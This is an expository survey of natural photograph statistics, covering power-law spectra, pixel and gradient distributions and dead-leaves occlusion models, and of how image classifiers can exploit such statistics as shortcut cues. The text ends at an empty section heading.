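# The statistics of natural photographs and how image classifiers can exploit them as shortcuts

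## What image statistics are and what counts as a shortcut

Natural image statistics are the numerical regularities that photographs of the world share, almost regardless of subject. Neighbouring points tend to be about equally bright, and broad patches of light and dark account for far more of the variation in a picture than fine detail does. Television engineers built the first models of these regularities in the 1950s to transmit pictures efficiently, and vision scientists later used them to explain how eyes and brains encode light. Some of these statistics also differ between a beach and a street, or between one photo collection and another. A program trained to name what is in a picture can therefore get many answers right from the statistics alone, without learning what the objects look like.

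Photographs have such regularities because they are a tiny and unusual part of all possible images. A greyscale picture of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of 65,536 numbers, or a point in a space of 65,536 dimensions. Ruderman (1994) calls the volume that natural images occupy in that space infinitesimally small. Pictures of this size filled with random greys look like static on an untuned television. People have some sense of the regularities in photographs. *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (Simoncelli and Olshausen, 2001) describes a 1987 experiment in which Kersten asked people to fill in missing pixels in pictures with sixteen grey levels. A completely unpredictable pixel would carry four bits of information, but Kersten estimated from the share of correct guesses that the pixels carried about 1.4.

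### From light to stored numbers

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with one intensity value in a greyscale picture and three in a colour one. The meaning of these values depends on how much the camera has processed the sensor's signal.

Scene luminance is the amount of light that reaches the camera from a point in the scene. A sensor responds roughly in proportion to it, and a "raw" file keeps that proportion. The logarithm of luminance, or log luminance, turns ratios into differences, so a shadow that halves the light lowers log luminance by the same amount on a white wall as on a dark hedge. Simoncelli (2005), in *Statistical Modeling of Photographic Images*, used raw photographs of New York streets and took logs before computing any correlations.

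An ordinary JPEG file stores neither of these. The camera applies a gamma curve that assigns more of the 256 levels to dark tones, where human eyes are better at telling shades apart. The International Color Consortium's *sRGB* entry gives the usual curve exactly. A linear intensity C between 0 and 1 becomes 1.055 C^(1/2.4) − 0.055, except very near black (C up to 0.0031308), where it becomes 12.92 C. A point with half the maximum light is therefore stored as about 188 out of 255, not 128. Image classifiers normally read these gamma-coded values, whereas much of the older vision science worked with luminance or its log. The curve changes a histogram a great deal, so applying a statistic from one literature to the other takes some care.

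### Counting and comparing pixels

The intensity histogram counts how many pixels have each value. It does not record their positions, so shuffling the pixels leaves it unchanged. Its mean is the picture's average brightness, and its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is a rough measure of contrast.

Pairwise correlation takes the relative positions of pixels into account. It measures whether, across all pairs of pixels a fixed distance apart, one tends to be brighter than average when the other is. Simoncelli plotted pairs 1, 4 and 16 pixels apart and found that their values were highly correlated, though less so as the distance grew. Pooling pairs from all over the picture is convenient, but it relies on the assumption that the statistics are the same everywhere in the picture (translation invariance). This is not quite true, since sky tends to be at the top.

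A distribution has heavy tails when extreme values occur much more often than in a Gaussian (bell curve) of the same variance. For example, if a row of pixels crosses a clear sky and one bright flagpole, the differences between neighbouring pixels might be 0 in 98 cases, +10 in one and −10 in another. The variance of these differences is 2, so the two nonzero values lie about seven standard deviations from the mean. Kurtosis, the fourth moment divided by the squared variance, measures how heavy the tails are. It is 3 for a Gaussian and 50 for these differences.

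### Splitting a picture into waves

The Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of waves, each a regular pattern of light and dark stripes. Fleet and Jepson (2005), in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, describe it as a change of basis: the same picture in different coordinates, with nothing lost. For a grid X of width W and height H, the formula in Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, long the standard image classifiers), amounts to

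$$F[k,l]=\frac{1}{\sqrt{WH}}\sum_{w=0}^{W-1}\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}X[w,h]\,e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{kw}{W}+\frac{lh}{H}\right)}$$

Here k and l are the numbers of light-dark cycles the wave completes across and down the picture. The sum is large when the picture's light and dark areas line up with the wave's stripes. Each F[k,l] is a complex number with a size and an angle. The squared size is the power at that frequency, and the angle is the phase, which determines where the stripes are.

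A picture one pixel high and four wide, with values 10, 6, 2 and 2, can be split by hand into a mean and two waves. The mean is 5. The slow wave completes one cycle along the row, and the fast wave changes sign at every pixel. Multiplying the values by +1, −1, +1 and −1, adding the results and dividing by four gives the fast wave's amplitude, (10 − 6 + 2 − 2)/4 = 1. Subtracting the mean and the fast wave from the row leaves the slow wave.

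| Part | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| One cycle | 4 | 2 | −4 | −2 | 40 |
| Two cycles | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Sum | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 144 |

The powers add up to 144, the sum of the squared pixel values. Without the mean, they add up to 44, which is four times the variance. The slow wave accounts for 40 of the 44, so most of the variation in this row is slow. The formula splits that 40 into two mirror-image coefficients of 20 each, a symmetry that every real-valued picture has.

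Sliding only the slow wave one pixel to the right changes the row to 4, 8, 8, 0. The mean, variance and power at each frequency stay the same, but the picture is different because the slow wave's phase has changed. If the ends of the row are joined into a ring, the pairwise correlations also stay the same at every distance. In general, when statistics do not depend on position, the power spectrum and the full set of pairwise correlations carry the same information, and both are called "second-order statistics". Edges and contours depend on how many waves line up at one spot, so they belong to higher-order statistics, which involve three or more pixels jointly.

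Phase matters a great deal in real photographs. According to a University of Auckland page on image processing, removing the phase makes the objects in an image unrecognisable, but their boundaries can still be found if only the amplitude is removed. When Simoncelli gave random noise the power spectrum of a typical photograph, he got images that looked like clouds.

Waves in two dimensions also have an orientation. One of Brayer's examples has 4 cycles across the image and 16 down, so its stripes are nearly horizontal. Swapping the numbers would make them nearly vertical. Either way, the overall frequency is √(4² + 16²), or about 16.5 cycles per image. Researchers often average the power over all orientations at each overall frequency, which reduces a two-dimensional spectrum to one curve. This removes the information about orientation, so a scene full of horizontal stripes and a scene full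 of vertical ones can produce the same curve.

The power spectrum of natural images is close to a power law, P = A/f^α, where P is power, f is spatial frequency, and α is typically near 2. When α = 2, doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter. Taking logs gives log P = log A − α log f, a straight line with slope −α, which is why nearly every plot of image spectra has logarithmic axes.

### Why an ordinary test set misses a shared cue

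An image classifier is a function that takes in pixels and outputs a score for each class, using a very large number of adjustable weights. During training, an optimiser runs the function on labelled pictures and repeatedly nudges the weights to lower the error. Because nothing in this procedure refers to objects, any function of the pixels that lowers the error is acceptable.

Researchers then score the network on pictures they held back. Usually they shuffle one large collection and split it, so that the training and test sets follow the same distribution (called "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed). This test detects memorisation, because a network that had only stored its training pictures would fail on new ones, but it does not detect reliance on a cue that is present in both sets.

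*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which the researchers trained a small fully connected network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the researchers put the shapes elsewhere, because it had learned location. At least three rules fit the original data: shape, location, and a count of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. These rules agree on every picture drawn from the same source as the training data, so an i.i.d. test of any size gives them the same score. Only an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, on pictures gathered or altered differently, can distinguish them. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional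 network's design would have prevented it from learning the location rule.

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on i.i.d. test data but fails on out-of-distribution (OOD) tests where the intended rule would succeed. They concede that which rule counts as intended depends on who is judging. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that researchers object to correlations on four grounds: that they are irrelevant to the task, that they do not generalise, that a human would not use them, or that they do harm. An image statistic can be acceptable on one of these grounds and objectionable on another. For example, if forests and beaches differ in their spectra, the difference may well generalise to new photographs, but no person would give it as a reason for saying "forest".

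There is also no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) describes three lines of work, which identify shortcuts by failure under distribution shift, by a non-causal link to the label, or by fragility under adversarial changes to the input. The paper's own definition compares two features on pairs of images where the features disagree, and checks which feature the model's mistakes follow. The paper then proves that, if a fully correct feature exists, any classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut relative to that feature. Saying that a network takes shortcuts therefore conveys very little unless one also names the cue.

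For image statistics the OOD definition is the practical one, because an experimenter can often change a spectrum while leaving the object perfectly recognisable.

### Shared by all photographs, different between classes, used by a network

Three claims about a statistic are easy to run together, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

A statistic may be common to all photographs; the standard example is steep spectral falloff. If the falloff exponent has the same distribution among cats as among dogs, knowing it doesn't change the odds that a picture shows a cat, so the exponent alone is useless as a cue. A network can still depend on the falloff in a looser sense. If every training picture had a steep falloff, flattening it may disrupt the network's output. A drop in accuracy after such a change therefore shows that the network is fragile, but not that it used the falloff to tell classes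 apart.

A statistic is a possible cue if it differs between classes in a particular collection, which can be checked with only the pictures and their labels. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, checked this for JPEG compression settings, which leave traces in the pixels that people rarely notice. On a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a complete one, they found a small association between compression settings and object class, 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, a standard labelled photo collection, and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. Such a check doesn't show whether the difference is an accident of how the photos were collected or a stable fact about the world. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which is about software that picks algorithms rather than about pictures, defines a spurious feature as one that adds information about the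 answer beyond what the core feature supplies during training, but adds none in deployment. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the data, while shortcut learning, in the same paper's account, begins only when a predictor relies on the feature.

Whether a network relies on a shortcut depends on the particular trained network, so the data alone cannot show it. Finding the information inside the network is not enough either. Stojnić and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier (a probe) to predict compression settings from a network's internal features at well above chance, but a network may carry information that has no effect on its answers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) documents this in vision transformers (another common type of image network) that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could recover the count from the objects' internal vectors,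 yet swapping those vectors did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, swapping them changed the prediction even though the probe recovered little. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend removing or changing the information and checking whether the network's behaviour changes as expected.

Stojnić and colleagues recompressed the ImageNet-1k training pictures using 22 combinations of settings, assigned one combination to each class, and varied how often a picture got its class's combination instead of a random one. They then trained a network on each version. As the link between class and compression settings grew stronger, accuracy fell on the original test pictures but rose on test pictures recompressed by the same class-by-class scheme. Testing only on the matching pictures would have made the networks appear to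 be getting better at recognising objects.

Using a cue is not necessarily an error. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, note that when a shortcut feature and a core feature are correlated, the statistically optimal classifier may use both, so they count only reliance beyond that optimum as bias. They can compute the optimum because they generated the data themselves. Nobody knows the optimum for photographs, and the suspected cue is also harder to isolate in them, because a filter that removes a band of frequencies also removes part of the object's outline and texture.

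## 1987 to 2001: how image power falls with spatial frequency, and why

The steep decline of power with frequency became a standard fact about photographs through vision science. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, objected that theories of the visual cortex rested mostly on how cells respond to checkerboards, gratings and random dots. Researchers seemed to believe that natural scenes varied too much for any general description. Field used six photographs to look for such a description.

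### The measurements

The six pictures came from around England and Greece. They showed no buildings or roads, but Field did not check that they were typical and warned that the sample might be biased. A laser densitometer turned each negative into 256 by 256 pixels by measuring how dark the film was, so the pixel values were closer to log luminance than to the gamma-coded values in a JPEG. Lenses and film blur fine detail, which makes the measured spectrum steeper. To correct for this, Field photographed a point of light with the same camera and film and measured how much it spread. In all six pictures the amplitude, averaged over orientation, fell roughly as 1/f, so the power fell as 1/f². Field expected exceptions, such as pictures of grass or the night sky.

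Burton and Moorhead published similar measurements that year in *Color and spatial structure in natural scenes* (1987). Tolhurst, Tadmor and Chao then used a larger sample to show how rough the rule is, in *Amplitude spectra of natural images* (1992). Amplitude slopes in their 135 photographs ranged from −0.8 to −1.5, with a mean of −1.2. The power exponent α therefore ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 and averaged 2.4. Between 1 and 16 cycles per image, power drops about 84-fold when α is 1.6 and 4,096-fold when it is 3.0.

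The most precise figure of the period comes from a much narrower set of scenes. Ruderman and Bialek, in *Statistics of Natural Images*, photographed a New Jersey wood in spring with a video still camera, calibrated the pixels against luminance and took logs. They placed the camera at random points along a path and turned it until no nearby object was in view, tilting it by less than 10 degrees to keep out sky and ground. Their set had 45 views 15 degrees across and 25 telephoto views 3 degrees across. The two groups overlap in frequency, and together they cover about 2.5 decades, or a 300-fold range. Over that range the power followed

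$$S(k)=\frac{A}{k^{2-\eta}},\qquad \eta=0.19\pm0.01$$

where k is spatial frequency in cycles per degree. The exponent is therefore 1.81. The small error applies to distant woodland seen from a path, and the spread in Tolhurst's sample shows that it can't be carried over to photographs in general.

Van der Schaaf and van Hateren published more outdoor measurements in 1996, and van Hateren's collection of about 4,200 nature photographs became a common test bed. In *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations*, Koroteev and Aistov (2022) cut 12,000 patches of 128 by 128 pixels from about 4,000 of those photographs and averaged the spectra. They found a slope of about −2 over somewhat more than one decade of frequency.

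### Why a world without a preferred scale gives a power law

Ruderman and Bialek offered a reason to expect such a spectrum. A set of photographs contains objects at all distances, so no particular size in the image should stand out. If so, zooming in or out changes each picture but leaves the statistics of the whole set the same, a property known as scale invariance.

They tested this without any Fourier analysis. They averaged log contrast over blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels on a side, divided each result by its own standard deviation and plotted the six distributions. The curves lay on top of one another. (They were also far from Gaussian, which is a separate regularity.)

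For the spectrum, scale invariance means that multiplying every frequency by a zoom factor a can change the power only by an overall constant c(a):

$$S(ak)=c(a)\,S(k)$$

Zooming by a and then by b is the same as zooming once by ab, so c(ab) = c(a)c(b). The only well-behaved functions with this property are powers, c(a) = a^(−α). Setting k = 1 in S(ak) = c(a)S(k) then gives S(a) = S(1)·a^(−α), a power law. Any other shape contains a special frequency that zooming would move. For instance, a spectrum that fell as e^(−k/10) would start to drop sharply at around 10 cycles.

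This argument fixes the form of the spectrum but not the exponent. Field obtained the exponent from a stricter assumption, that the contrast energy between a frequency f and a multiple nf stays the same at any viewing distance. Walking away from a scene shrinks everything in it, and so moves the energy to higher frequencies. Let g(f) be the power at each point of the two-dimensional frequency plane. All the waves of overall frequency f lie on a ring of circumference 2πf, so the assumption becomes

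$$\int_{f}^{nf} g(f')\,2\pi f'\,df' = K \quad\text{for every } f$$

The integral is independent of f only if the quantity inside it is proportional to 1/f′, so g(f) must equal k/f², where k is a constant. The energy in the band is then 2πk ln n. An octave is a doubling of frequency (n = 2), so every octave contains energy 2πk ln 2, whether it runs from 2 to 4 cycles or from 4 to 8. The energy stays the same because going up an octave cuts the power at each point to a quarter and makes the area of the ring-shaped band four times as large.

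The energy per octave in the six photographs Field analysed varied from picture to picture, but no octave consistently had more than the others. This mattered for the theory of vision because Field modelled cells in the visual cortex as filters with a constant width in octaves, and the outputs of these filters all have about the same variance on pictures with a 1/f² spectrum.

When the exponent isn't 2, energy per octave varies with frequency. Each octave holds about 14% more energy than the one below it with Ruderman and Bialek's exponent of 1.81, and about 24% less with Tolhurst's mean of 2.4. Both spectra are still scale-invariant in a looser sense, because the energy changes by the same factor from each octave to the next.

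### How much of a picture a low-pass filter keeps

Equal energy per octave gives a quick estimate of what a filter removes. In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the frequencies along each axis run from 1 to 16 cycles per image, which is four octaves. A low-pass filter of radius r keeps every wave with an overall frequency up to r, and the share of the variance it keeps is

$$\frac{\int_1^r f^{-2}\,2\pi f\,df}{\int_1^{16} f^{-2}\,2\pi f\,df}=\frac{\ln r}{\ln 16}$$

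A radius of 11 keeps ln 11/ln 16, or about 86%. A radius of 4.25 still keeps about 52%.

The estimate assumes that power is exactly 1/f² in every direction, replaces a grid of separate waves with a continuous plane, and leaves out the corners of the grid, where diagonal waves reach 16√2, or about 22.6 cycles. Adding up 1/f² over the actual grid gives 85% and 58%, so the continuous formula is close for the wide filter and rather low for the narrow one. The exponent matters about as much. The continuous formula gives 92% and 66% with an exponent of 2.4, and 83% and 46% with 1.81.

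Few waves carry this variance. Of the 1,024 Fourier coefficients of such a picture, 377 lie within a radius of 11 and only 61 within a radius of 4.25. A filter that keeps only those 61 discards 94% of the coefficients and still keeps more than half of the variance, but the resulting picture is badly blurred.

The calculation also assumes that the average spectrum is the same all over the picture. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) checked the consequences of that assumption on CIFAR-10, a set of labelled 32-by-32 colour photographs widely used to train classifiers. The theorem it tested strictly holds only for infinitely large images, but it held approximately for the 50,000 pictures examined. Their average power was highest at low frequencies and fell towards high ones, as expected.

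### Edges or object sizes

Scale invariance describes the pictures but does not explain what in the world produces it. The older explanation, which Carlson suggested in 1978, was that the spectra of natural images simply reflect the presence of edges. A row of pixels that steps from dark to light has a power spectrum that falls as 1/f². *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (Zylberberg, Pfau and DeWeese, 2012) traces the long dispute that followed.

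The matching exponents are misleading because the edge's power falls as 1/f² along a line, while the photograph's falls as 1/f² when averaged over all orientations in a plane. A long straight edge has power at only one orientation, perpendicular to the edge. Averaging over orientation spreads that power around a ring whose circumference grows with f, so the average falls as 1/f³. Isolated edges should therefore give photographs an exponent of 3.

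In 1997 Ruderman proposed that the sizes of objects explain how image power falls with spatial frequency. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, describe Ruderman's model in detail. Someone walks around an endless plane, repeatedly picking a thin cardboard cut-out at random, painting it a random shade of grey and dropping it. Later cut-outs cover earlier ones, as near objects hide far ones. Pictures made this way are called "dead leaves" images, and Matheron studied their mathematics in 1968.

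The correlation between two pixels in such a picture depends only on whether they show the same cut-out. To find out, take the topmost cut-out that covers at least one of them. If it covers both, they have the same grey, and if it covers only one, their greys are unrelated. Writing p₂(q) for the probability that a newly dropped cut-out covers both of two pixels a distance q apart, and p₁(q) for the probability that it covers exactly one, the probability that they show the same object is

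$$P_{\text{same}}(q)=\frac{p_2(q)}{p_1(q)+p_2(q)}$$

Suppose that the cut-outs are discs and that the number with diameter s is proportional to s^(−γ). A disc can cover both pixels only if its diameter is greater than q, and its chance of landing on a given spot grows with its area, s². Adding up s²·s^(−γ) over all diameters above q gives something proportional to q^(−(γ−3)). The denominator hardly changes with q as long as q is much larger than the smallest discs, because then most discs that hit either pixel hit only one. The correlation therefore falls as q^(−(γ−3)), and its Fourier transform, the power spectrum, falls as

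$$P(f)\propto\frac{1}{f^{\,5-\gamma}}$$

Ruderman and Bialek's exponent of 1.81 corresponds to γ = 3.19. The correlation then falls by only about 12% for each doubling of distance.

Ruderman treated γ as adjustable. Lee, Mumford and Huang (2001), in *Occlusion models for natural images*, set it to 3, which *The dead leaves model* describes as the case of strict scale invariance. With γ = 3, the discs in each octave of size cover the same total area, and the spectrum is 1/f². Because there are infinitely many octaves, such a model needs a smallest and a largest disc.

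The two explanations predict different results for discs that are all the same size. If sharp boundaries between overlapping objects are enough, the sizes of the objects should not matter, and these discs should still give a power law. If sizes are responsible, the discs should not give one, and in other pictures the slope should change with γ. The first simulations seemed to support the boundary explanation. Balboa, Tyler and Grzywacz (2001) generated pictures with exponentially distributed sizes and found spectra very close to a power law, which Ruderman's analysis had ruled out for such sizes. They concluded that occlusion was the cause. Hsiao and Millane (2005) then found that partly transparent discs with power-law sizes produce a power law, so occlusion is not necessary, and that opaque discs with other size distributions can fail to produce one, so it is not sufficient.

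Zylberberg and colleagues derived the correlations for discs of any transparency. When disc sizes follow a power law, transparency multiplies the correlations by a constant but doesn't change their exponent. They checked this on simulated pictures with γ = 3.2, each made from a million discs. The predicted exponent for the correlations was −0.2, and the fitted values ranged from −0.24 for opaque discs to −0.21 for the most transparent ones. When they made every disc 25 pixels wide, the correlation vanished beyond 25 pixels and the spectrum had ripples at multiples of about 10 cycles per image, the frequency that matches the disc size.

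Koroteev and Aistov found the same pattern with square patches. A size exponent of γ = 3 gave a slope close to −2, and across a range of exponents the slope's magnitude fitted 5 − γ. Patches of a single size gave ripples around a slope of about −3, as expected from the argument about isolated edges. Balboa's spectra were probably nearly straight because the mixture of sizes was broad enough to smooth out the ripples, leaving a gradual bend that looked like a straight line over a limited range of frequencies.

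X-ray images support the size explanation. In a mammogram, tissues overlap without hiding one another, yet the spectra still follow power laws, typically with larger exponents than in photographs. Zylberberg and colleagues conclude that a power-law distribution of sizes is the likely common cause.

The model's weak point is the evidence about real objects. To estimate correlations within and between objects, Ruderman divided photographs into regions by hand, counting leaves as parts of a tree and a log in the river as a separate object. He admitted that there was no entirely objective way to do this. The apparent size of an object also depends on its distance. Identical trees scattered evenly over flat ground would give γ = 3, because the number of trees at a given distance is proportional to that distance and their apparent size is inversely proportional to it. But this ignores that near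 trees hide far ones and that real objects come in many sizes. The model shows that power-law sizes are enough to produce the spectrum, but it doesn't explain why objects in the world would have such sizes.

Ruderman turned every pixel of the woodland pictures black or white, depending on whether it was darker or lighter than the picture's average log luminance, and η rose only from 0.19 to 0.20. The slope evidently depends much more on where the regions lie than on their exact greys. The gamma curve in ordinary image files is a far milder change, so it should not alter the exponent much.

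Gaussian noise can have any exponent, so Batterman and Woodward are wrong to take η = 0.19 as a sign that the pictures have structure that Gaussian data lack. Randono (2025), in *Cloud Diffusion Part 1*, describes how to make such noise by taking the Fourier transform of random noise, dividing each coefficient by a power of its frequency, and transforming back. The result, like Simoncelli's noise images, contains no objects. So although a world of objects with power-law sizes would produce a power-law spectrum, finding that spectrum in a picture does not show that the picture contains objects or edges.

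### Single pictures and different kinds of scene

Ruderman and Bialek stressed that scale invariance is a property of the set of pictures, not of each picture. A single picture can have a dominant size, such as that of the face in a portrait or the stones in a photograph of gravel. Averaging over many pictures blends these sizes, so the average spectrum can be almost perfectly straight even if the spectra of single pictures bend.

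Average exponents also differ slightly between scenes on land and under water, and between natural and man-made scenes, according to Zylberberg and colleagues. Nevado, Turiel and Parga (2000), in *Scene dependence of the non-gaussian scaling properties of natural images*, found something similar for another statistic, the way local changes in contrast at one scale relate to those at a larger scale. In 200 of van Hateren's pictures, the relation had the same mathematical form in 375 of 400 cases. But its main parameter varied from picture to picture, and between groups of pictures they had chosen by type of scene, such as dense woodland without sky.

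These departures from the shared trend are possible cues for a classifier, and later researchers used them to sort scenes by category.

### The same law in modern image collections

Image classifiers learn from collections that look very different from photographs of a New Jersey wood. The pictures are mostly of single objects, often man-made, and have usually been cropped, compressed and resized. Power still falls steeply with spatial frequency in all of these collections, though the exponents differ.

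Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Everything at Every Scale*, measured CIFAR-10 and two versions of ImageNet, 128 and 256 pixels wide. They fitted the power at spatial frequency k with C(k² + k₀²)^(−a), where the constant k₀ flattens the curve at the very lowest frequencies. Well above k₀, the power exponent is 2a, which is 2.10 for CIFAR-10 and 2.12 for both versions of ImageNet. The spectra deviated from the fit at the highest frequencies, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the limited number of pixels because the deviation was smaller at higher resolution. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports 2.46 for ImageNet, with an almost perfectly straight fit. Randono measured about 3 for STL-10, another collection of object photographs, using greyscale pictures of 96 by 96 pixels.

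| Measurement | Pictures | Power exponent α |
|---|---|---|
| Field | 6 nature photographs | about 2 |
| Tolhurst, Tadmor and Chao | 135 photographs | 1.6 to 3.0, mean 2.4 |
| Ruderman and Bialek | 70 woodland photographs | 1.81 |
| Koroteev and Aistov | about 4,000 nature photographs | about 2 |
| Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.10 |
| Chen and colleagues | ImageNet, two sizes | 2.12 |
| *The Shape of Events* | ImageNet | 2.46 |
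| Randono | STL-10 | about 3 |

Two of these figures describe the same collection and differ by 0.34, so part of the disagreement must come from the method. Chen and colleagues fitted a curve with a flattened low end, while *The Shape of Events* fitted a straight line between 2% and 25% of the maximum frequency. The methods also differ in how they handle borders. A Fourier transform treats a picture as a repeating tile, so opposite edges meet in an artificial jump that adds power along the horizontal and vertical axes. Chen and colleagues avoided the jump by using a cosine transform, which in effect continues the picture with its mirror image. Randono masked the affected frequencies and fitted a line to all the remaining points in the frequency plane. Most of those points lie at high frequencies, where shrinking a photograph may already have removed some power, and this could explain part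 of the unusually steep slope.

A different kind of measurement gives a similar range of exponents. Levi and Oz, whose work Batterman and Woodward describe, calculated the main independent patterns of variation in several image collections and ranked them by variance. The variance of the i-th pattern fell as i^(−1−δ), with δ no greater than 1/2 in any of the real collections. If these patterns are roughly waves, the number below frequency f grows as f², so the power exponent is 2 + 2δ, which is at most 3 for these collections.

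The way a camera records a scene can shift the exponent even further. *The Shape of Events* found an exponent of 1.48 in a version of ImageNet for event cameras, which register changes in brightness instead of brightness itself. Comparing the spectra of two classes or collections therefore requires processing and fitting them in the same way, because a change of method can shift the exponent more than the kind of scene does.

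## 1994 to 2001: the distribution of pixel intensities and of differences between neighbouring pixels

Two pictures with the same power spectrum can still differ in how often each brightness occurs and in how brightness changes from one pixel to the next. From 1994 on, researchers measured the distributions of brightness and of these changes in sets of calibrated photographs. The distributions were far from Gaussian but regular enough for simple formulas to describe them.

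### How often each brightness occurs

The largest survey of the period, Huang and Mumford's *Statistics of Natural Images and Models* (1999), used about 4,000 of van Hateren's photographs, each 1,024 by 1,536 pixels. The photographs' pixel values are proportional to luminance and have about 12 bits of precision (Frazor and Geisler, 2006), which gives 4,096 levels, compared with 256 in an ordinary JPEG. The calibration leaves an unknown multiplying constant in each picture. Huang and Mumford took the logarithm of the pixel values, which turns this constant into an added one, and then subtracted each picture's average to remove it.

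The resulting histogram had a standard deviation of 0.79, so a pixel one standard deviation above average was about 2.2 times as bright as an average one. Its kurtosis was 4.56, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. The centre looked like a bell curve, but the dark side had an exponential tail, which falls off much more slowly than a Gaussian tail.

The intensity histogram was also lopsided. Huang and Mumford attributed this largely to the sky, which fills part of many pictures and is nearly always bright. The histogram therefore carries some information about the scene, and a rule that only counted very bright pixels might do fairly well at telling open landscapes from dense woodland.

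### Neighbouring pixels and local filters

Huang and Mumford then subtracted the log luminances of horizontally adjacent pixels. The differences had a standard deviation of 0.26, so neighbours typically differed in luminance by about a quarter. If two pixels each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). With σ = 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.26 for the differences, ρ is about 0.95.

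Mutual information measures dependence of any kind, in bits. It was 1.80 bits between neighbouring pixels, but only about 0.03 bits between their sum and their difference. Almost all of the dependence between neighbours therefore comes from their similar brightness, and their difference is nearly independent of their sum.

Neighbouring pixels were less alike in the New Jersey woodland. Ruderman (1994), in *The statistics of natural images*, predicted each pixel from the one above or below it, and the typical error was nearly 70% of the pixels' own standard deviation. Using all eight surrounding pixels reduced the error to about 50%, and adding the next ring reduced it to 45%. If the correlation had been 0.95, the error from a single neighbour would have been about 32%. The fine texture of distant foliage probably explains much of the difference, though the cameras differed too.

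The differences between neighbours were much further from Gaussian than the intensities. Their kurtosis was 17.43, although Huang and Mumford warn that a few outliers can change this number a great deal. The histogram had a sharp peak at zero and very long tails. A formula with two adjustable numbers, the generalised Laplace distribution, fitted it well:

$$f(x)\propto e^{-|x/s|^{a}}$$

Here x is the difference, s sets the width and a sets the shape. A Gaussian has a = 2, and a distribution that falls exponentially on both sides has a = 1. The best fit was a = 0.55, which means a sharper peak and longer tails than either. Simoncelli (1999), in *Higher-order Statistical Models of Visual Images*, likewise found the distributions were highly non-Gaussian but simple to describe.

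The usual explanation is that most neighbouring pixels lie on the same surface and have nearly the same brightness, while a few pairs straddle a boundary and differ a lot.

Subtracting neighbouring pixels is the simplest case of a linear filter, which multiplies the pixels in a small patch by fixed weights and adds the results. The first layer of a convolutional network is made of such filters. Ruderman and Bialek tried a two-by-two-pixel filter that gives zero on a uniform patch. The histogram of its output fell exponentially, by a factor of almost 10,000 from the most common values to the rarest they could plot. Almost every other local filter that gives zero on a uniform patch also produced exponential tails. Simoncelli and Olshausen describe the same sharp peak and long tails for Gabor filters, which respond to a short stretch of stripes with a particular width and orientation.

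A single filter of this kind is enough to show that the joint distribution of pixels in photographs is not Gaussian, because any weighted sum of jointly Gaussian pixels would also be Gaussian.

### What averaging over blocks says about distant pixels

Ruderman and Bialek's block-averaging test, described earlier as evidence for scale invariance, also shows how far apart pixels can be and still depend on each other. Each block of 32 by 32 pixels averages 1,024 values. By the central limit theorem, an average of many values is close to Gaussian if the values are independent, or if each depends only on its near neighbours. If pixels more than four apart were independent, a block would behave roughly like 64 independent patches. Averaging them would divide the excess of the kurtosis over 3 by 64, so the heavy tails should almost disappear. Instead, the histogram for these blocks had the same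 shape as the one for single pixels, so pixels on opposite sides of a block must still depend on each other.

The shape alone doesn't prove that distant pixels are correlated. They could have unrelated brightness but share the same level of contrast, and that would also keep the average from becoming Gaussian. The width of the histogram settles the matter. If C(i, j) is the covariance of pixels i and j, the variance of an average over N by N pixels is

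$$\sigma_N^2=\frac{1}{N^4}\sum_{i,j}C(i,j)$$

where the sum runs over all pairs of pixels in the block. With short-range correlations, only nearby pairs contribute, so the sum grows as N² and the width σ_N falls as 1/N. Blocks 32 pixels wide would keep 3% of the original width. Ruderman found that the width fell only as about N^(−0.2), which leaves half of it.

This figure does not quite match the power spectrum. With η = 0.19, the correlation falls with distance r as r^(−0.19), the variance of block averages falls as N^(−0.19), and the width falls as N^(−0.095), so 32-pixel blocks should have kept about 72% of the single-pixel width. Ruderman calls the discrepancy something of a mystery and suggests that scaling may be imperfect or differ between directions. Another likely cause is that Ruderman set the mean of every picture to zero, which removes the variation at the largest scale. In pictures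 256 pixels wide, the remaining variance is then roughly proportional to N^(−0.19) − 256^(−0.19). This gives 32-pixel blocks 51% of the single-pixel width, close to the measured half.

Huang and Mumford checked the long-range correlations on their much larger collection. For horizontal separations of 4 to 32 pixels, they obtained the same η of 0.19. At greater distances, the differences grew faster than the scaling law predicts, and faster vertically than horizontally. Bright sky above darker ground is the likely reason. Scale invariance is therefore very accurate for small neighbourhoods but only approximate across a whole picture.

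### Dividing by local contrast

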